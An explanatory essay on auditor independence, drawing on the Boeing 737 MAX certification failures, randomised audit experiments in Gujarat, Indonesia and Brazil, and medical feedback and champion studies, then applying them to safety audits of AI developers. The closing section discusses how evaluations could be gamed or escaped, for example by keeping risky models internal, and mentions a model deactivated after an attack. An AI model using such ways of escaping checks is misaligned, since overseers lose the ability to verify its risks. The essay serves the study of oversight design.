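The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

Boeing's representatives had come across several of the warning signs:

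- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had written that presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative questioned what would happen if MCAS activated again and again, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft. Boeing made small adjustments but found "No real requirement violation", and nobody told the FAA.
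- Several representatives knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, a delay he found "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four.
- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. Boeing went on delivering them without telling the FAA or the airlines.

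Another representative asked what a false sensor reading would do to MCAS, which was very close to the right question, but colleagues gave reasons to dismiss the concern.

In most of these cases, no rule required the representatives to report a general concern to the FAA, so they broke none by keeping quiet. They judged each item against the written requirements, and an item could meet those while the aircraft remained dangerous. A resident examiner at a bank, by contrast, can object to an unsafe practice that no rule forbids. Boeing's representatives had closer access than any examiner because they worked on the design every day, but they were supposed to raise that kind of doubt with their own colleagues.

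The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents for MCAS, but later delegated the review to Boeing. When Boeing redesigned the software in March 2016 to push the nose down harder, it didn't update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company, whose staff learned of the change after the Lion Air crash. An international panel of aviation regulators thought that FAA specialists with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have spotted the danger.

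The committee found that even when FAA specialists spotted safety problems, their managers sometimes overruled them, as happened with the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that finished in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff replied.

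The FAA could withdraw a representative's authority for putting the company's interests first, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, an engineer stayed in the role for more than three years after the agency first had doubts about him. Boeing's managers had influence over a representative's pay and career every year.

Boeing's board offered no better protection. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, had warned since mid-2018 that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were endangering quality. He raised this with the head of the 737 programme, the company's lawyers and Muilenburg, then wrote to the board in February 2019. The board never answered, and the second crash happened less than three weeks after he wrote. Nothing links the production problems he described to either crash, but his experience shows that auditors who report to a board may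 not get a response.

The FAA told the committee in reply that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had also found the certification system effective and wanted to keep delegation. Delegation had coexisted with an excellent safety record for decades, but much of that record belonged to aircraft the FAA had certified under the older system, when it chose the engineers and spoke to them directly.

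### The reforms of 2020 and after

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation, but the FAA must now approve each representative a company chooses. The representatives can speak to the agency directly, and it assigns them advisers. A company supervisor who harasses or interferes with a representative can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them, and the FAA can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection that airline workers already had.

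These changes directly address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but they did not change who pays the representatives. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly when setting salaries and ranking staff for layoffs. Many employees also didn't understand how to report a safety concern, or doubted that they could do so without consequences.

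The panel was finishing its work in January 2024 when a door plug, which covers an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. Workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced the bolts that held it. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. It had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

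In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the aircraft did not comply. The 2020 Act was meant to prevent such pressure. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's representatives issuing them in alternate weeks.

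## Experiments on audits and on workplace champions

Boeing employed the people who approved its aircraft, and many of them said they had encountered undue pressure. This does not show how they would have behaved if someone else had chosen and paid them. An experiment could test that by randomly assigning people to different arrangements and comparing the results. No one appears to have run such an experiment at an AI developer. The closest ones involved factories in India, village roads in Indonesia, local governments in Brazil, and doctors.

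### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

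The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator did little more than formally review them. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

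J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from a research network that runs field experiments, explains that the regulator sought out researchers in 2009 to help it reform the system. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233, chosen at random, moved to a new one with four differences:

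- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

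Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect their work to be checked. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual emissions.

### Readings just below the limit

One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and that 73% fell in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

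Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors were making up figures, because the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the engineers' readings did not. Honest readings could also cluster there if plants spent just enough on filters to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet, but then the engineers' readings would have shown the same pattern. Some plants were even much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure a very low reading properly.

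The results for all pollutants together allow a rough count of false passes.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, per 100, according to the engineers | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| Readings over the limit, per 100, according to the auditors | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| False passes per 100 readings | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| False passes per 100 readings that were really over the limit | 65 | 14 |

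If 100 plants were each over the limit for one pollutant, auditors would pass about 65 of them under the old system and about 14 under the new one. With sampling error, the ranges are roughly 55 to 75 and 0 to 30. Both estimates subtract clean plants that auditors wrongly failed, so the true number of false passes could be somewhat higher.

Some auditors still reported falsely under the new system. For particulate matter, auditors reported 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

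Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at plants in the new system than at plants that had chosen the firm themselves. This is strong evidence that the new system changed the auditors' behaviour and did not simply attract more honest firms.

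### Cleaner plants, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

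A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate by a third to a half. Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A truthful audit therefore put a very dirty plant at risk of serious penalties, but a plant slightly over the limit could expect a letter and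 had little reason to change.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not test each one separately, but two non-randomised comparisons give some clues about their individual effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that the engineers might turn up there too.

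The researchers had good reasons to expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay and still invent readings. Repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to skip measurements if the fee did not cover their cost.

The changes cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution equipment, and brought benefits that the researchers tentatively valued at $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

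### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that had each received money to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Normally the government's audit agency examined about 4% of these projects. After the villages received their grants but before they started building, Olken told a random group that the agency would definitely audit their road, and it later did.

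He measured the theft independently of the auditors. His own engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. He also had several test roads built to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

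On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to just under 20%. However, project officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which doesn't show up as missing spending if the relatives do the work. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another.

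Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Olken thinks this may be because most of the auditors' findings were about procedure and could not have proved a crime. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. But the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials risked public embarrassment.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. Project officials had to account for their spending at village meetings, which were open to everyone but attended mostly by the local elite. In some villages, his team sent hundreds of invitations to these meetings, and attendance rose by about 40%. In others, it added anonymous comment forms and had someone read out a summary of the answers. Neither measure clearly reduced the total amount missing.

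The averages hide useful differences. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, probably because workers knew what the project owed them and had a strong reason to complain. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost, but the invitations had no effect on their theft, since no single villager lost much when a load of gravel disappeared. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Where the village government helped distribute them, leading villagers could steer the forms towards their supporters.

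### Municipal audits in Brazil

From 2003 the Brazilian government chose municipalities at random and audited their use of federal money. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, corruption there mostly consists of rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated invoices. The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, and *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Researchers could therefore compare municipalities that had already been audited with those being audited for the first time.

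*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. The reduction in corruption is much smaller than the one Olken found, which was eight percentage points, or nearly 30% of the missing money. One likely reason is that the Indonesian villages knew an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian municipalities had already had theirs and did not know whether the lottery would pick them again.

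The study in Brazil also used the audits to measure corruption. If officials had switched to forms of wrongdoing that auditors did not examine, as the project officials in Java may have done by hiring relatives, the figures would show an improvement.

An audit might reduce corruption because voters remove a mayor it exposes, or because officials become more afraid of being caught. In the working-paper version, Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of politicians' choices to estimate how much each mattered. They concluded that most of the reduction came from officials' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, because the lottery determined only who was audited, not what officials feared. But it fits the evidence from Gujarat, where the plants that faced the heaviest penalties cleaned up the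 most.

### Feedback to doctors

In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring how clinicians treat their patients, comparing the results with a standard, and telling the clinicians how they did. The latest edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, which summarises medical research, covers 292 randomised trials found by June 2020. In most of them, the feedback was meant to change how doctors prescribed drugs or ordered tests.

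On average, feedback increased the share of patients treated in the recommended way by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), for example from 60% to about 66%. That average gives more weight to larger trials. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate and judged that 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

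Feedback tended to work better in trials where:

- clinicians had plenty of room to improve;
- each person received their own results, not the team's;
- the comparison was with the best performers or a set target;
- a respected local colleague who already knew the clinician was involved;
- clinicians could discuss the results and had help in responding to them;
- the feedback came with a specific plan for doing better.

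Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers made no clear difference, and neither did measuring more things or letting clinicians help write the plan. Trials that repeated the feedback had smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers.

Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, so the evidence for them is much weaker than for the overall result. For example, hospitals that had a respected colleague available may have been better run in other ways. Trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback support only two of the recommendations, which are to compare clinicians with their peers instead of with nobody and to direct them to the problems that matter most.

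The local colleague in this list is a champion with a fairly modest role, using an existing relationship to get people to take a measurement seriously. Champions of responsible AI at Google and elsewhere often had to produce the evidence as well as persuade people to act on it.

### Do champions make a difference?

Many hospitals appoint champions to promote a new treatment, guideline or computer system. In others, an enthusiastic nurse or doctor takes on the job without being asked. For *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022) screened 7,566 records and found 35 studies that measured the effect of champions separately from other efforts such as training. Of these studies, 28 were from North America. No later review appears to have replaced theirs.

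The clearest result is on adoption of an innovation by a whole hospital or clinic, where five of the seven studies found more adoption if there was a champion. The evidence was mixed or scarce on whether individual staff or patients changed their behaviour and on whether patients' health improved.

Five out of seven is weaker support than it sounds, because the method behind it counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one. The studies measured such different things that Santos and colleagues could not combine the results into an average effect. They instead counted positive and negative findings, and called champions effective for a given purpose if there were at least four studies and at least 60% of them agreed.

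Most of the studies also recorded only whether a champion was present. They would count a nurse with one day a week for the job and the hospital director's support the same as one who put up a poster. Where champions were not assigned at random, they may have appeared in hospitals that already wanted to change, in which case that enthusiasm produced both the champion and the adoption. Santos and colleagues say researchers need more experiments to establish whether champions have any effect.

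Earlier reviews do not settle whether champions help. A 2016 review found that champions had a positive effect in 23 of 27 studies of health computer systems, but 24 of the 27 relied on interviews or similar methods. A 2018 review found only four studies that had assigned champions at random. A 2021 review of randomised trials in care homes concluded from three of them, with low certainty, that champions may help staff to follow guidelines. In those trials, champions were one part of a larger programme.

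A company that relies on champions to bring in safety evaluation is using a method with much weaker evidence than independent payment and repeat checks. The weak evidence doesn't show that champions are useless, and nobody has reported that they do harm, although Santos and colleagues point out that champions' time could go to something else.

### Applying the results to AI developers

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor probably applies best to AI, because AI auditors would share the motive behind it. Under the Illinois law, large developers will hire their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat's old system. The law requires auditors to be competent, but Gujarat's rules did too, and auditors there still passed most readings that were over the limit.

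The Gujarat experiment is less informative about evaluators such as METR, which take no fee but need the developer's permission to work there. Plants in Gujarat lost the power to choose their auditors and the power to pay them at the same time, so the experiment can't show the effect of losing only one.

Random assignment would also be hard to copy for AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants, mostly textile factories. There are only a few frontier developers, and evaluators specialise, so a lottery might send biosecurity experts to examine a company's monitoring software. An auditor would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients, and a regulator could choose a suitable evaluator for several years at a time instead of using a lottery.

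Repeat checks could work well for some evaluations. A second team could rerun a random fifth of a developer's tests, without telling the company in advance which ones. If a test has fixed tasks and automatic scoring, this might be easier than sampling chimney gas. But the company would have to keep the exact model version and settings it used available, which may not happen. OpenAI, for instance, deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack before outside investigators could question it.

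Much of a developer's safety case can't be checked in this way. No second measurement can test the claim that a model poses a very low risk of catastrophe. Nobody could pay an auditor for judging that risk accurately either, because the truth would become clear only if the catastrophe happened.

A regulator would also struggle to spot suspicious patterns. Duflo and colleagues could see that readings clustered just below the limit because they had more than a thousand to compare. A single result just below a threshold, like the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic, is not evidence that anyone adjusted it. Developers release too few major models, and the tests change too often, for a pattern like the one in Gujarat to show up quickly.

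The results on penalties should make AI regulators cautious about relying on disclosure alone. More truthful reports changed little at plants that were only slightly over the limit, because the regulator rarely punished them severely. A developer that expects only a critical paragraph in an outside report might also change little, unless customers or investors react. What happened to the road jobs in Java suggests that the scope of an audit matters too. If auditors examine only public releases, a company could keep its riskiest models for internal use and still get a good report.

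The health care trials apply mainly to routine work. Doctors prescribe the same drugs hundreds of times a year, so their records can be compared with those of their best colleagues. Developers have some tasks like this, such as reviewing alerts about AI agents, fixing known security flaws and completing required tests before a release. A team leader who learned that the best team reviewed its alerts twice as fast might well speed up their own team's reviews. But the same leader may take part in only a few major launch decisions a year, and a gain of six percentage points would offer little reassurance if one missed safeguard could cause a disaster.

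A large developer could test the effect of champions in an experiment, which health researchers have rarely managed to do. It could, for example, randomly assign champions to 20 of 40 product teams, give each champion a fixed number of paid hours a week for the role, and count how many of the required tests each team finishes before launch. The result would show whether champions get more tests done, but not whether the tests are any good.
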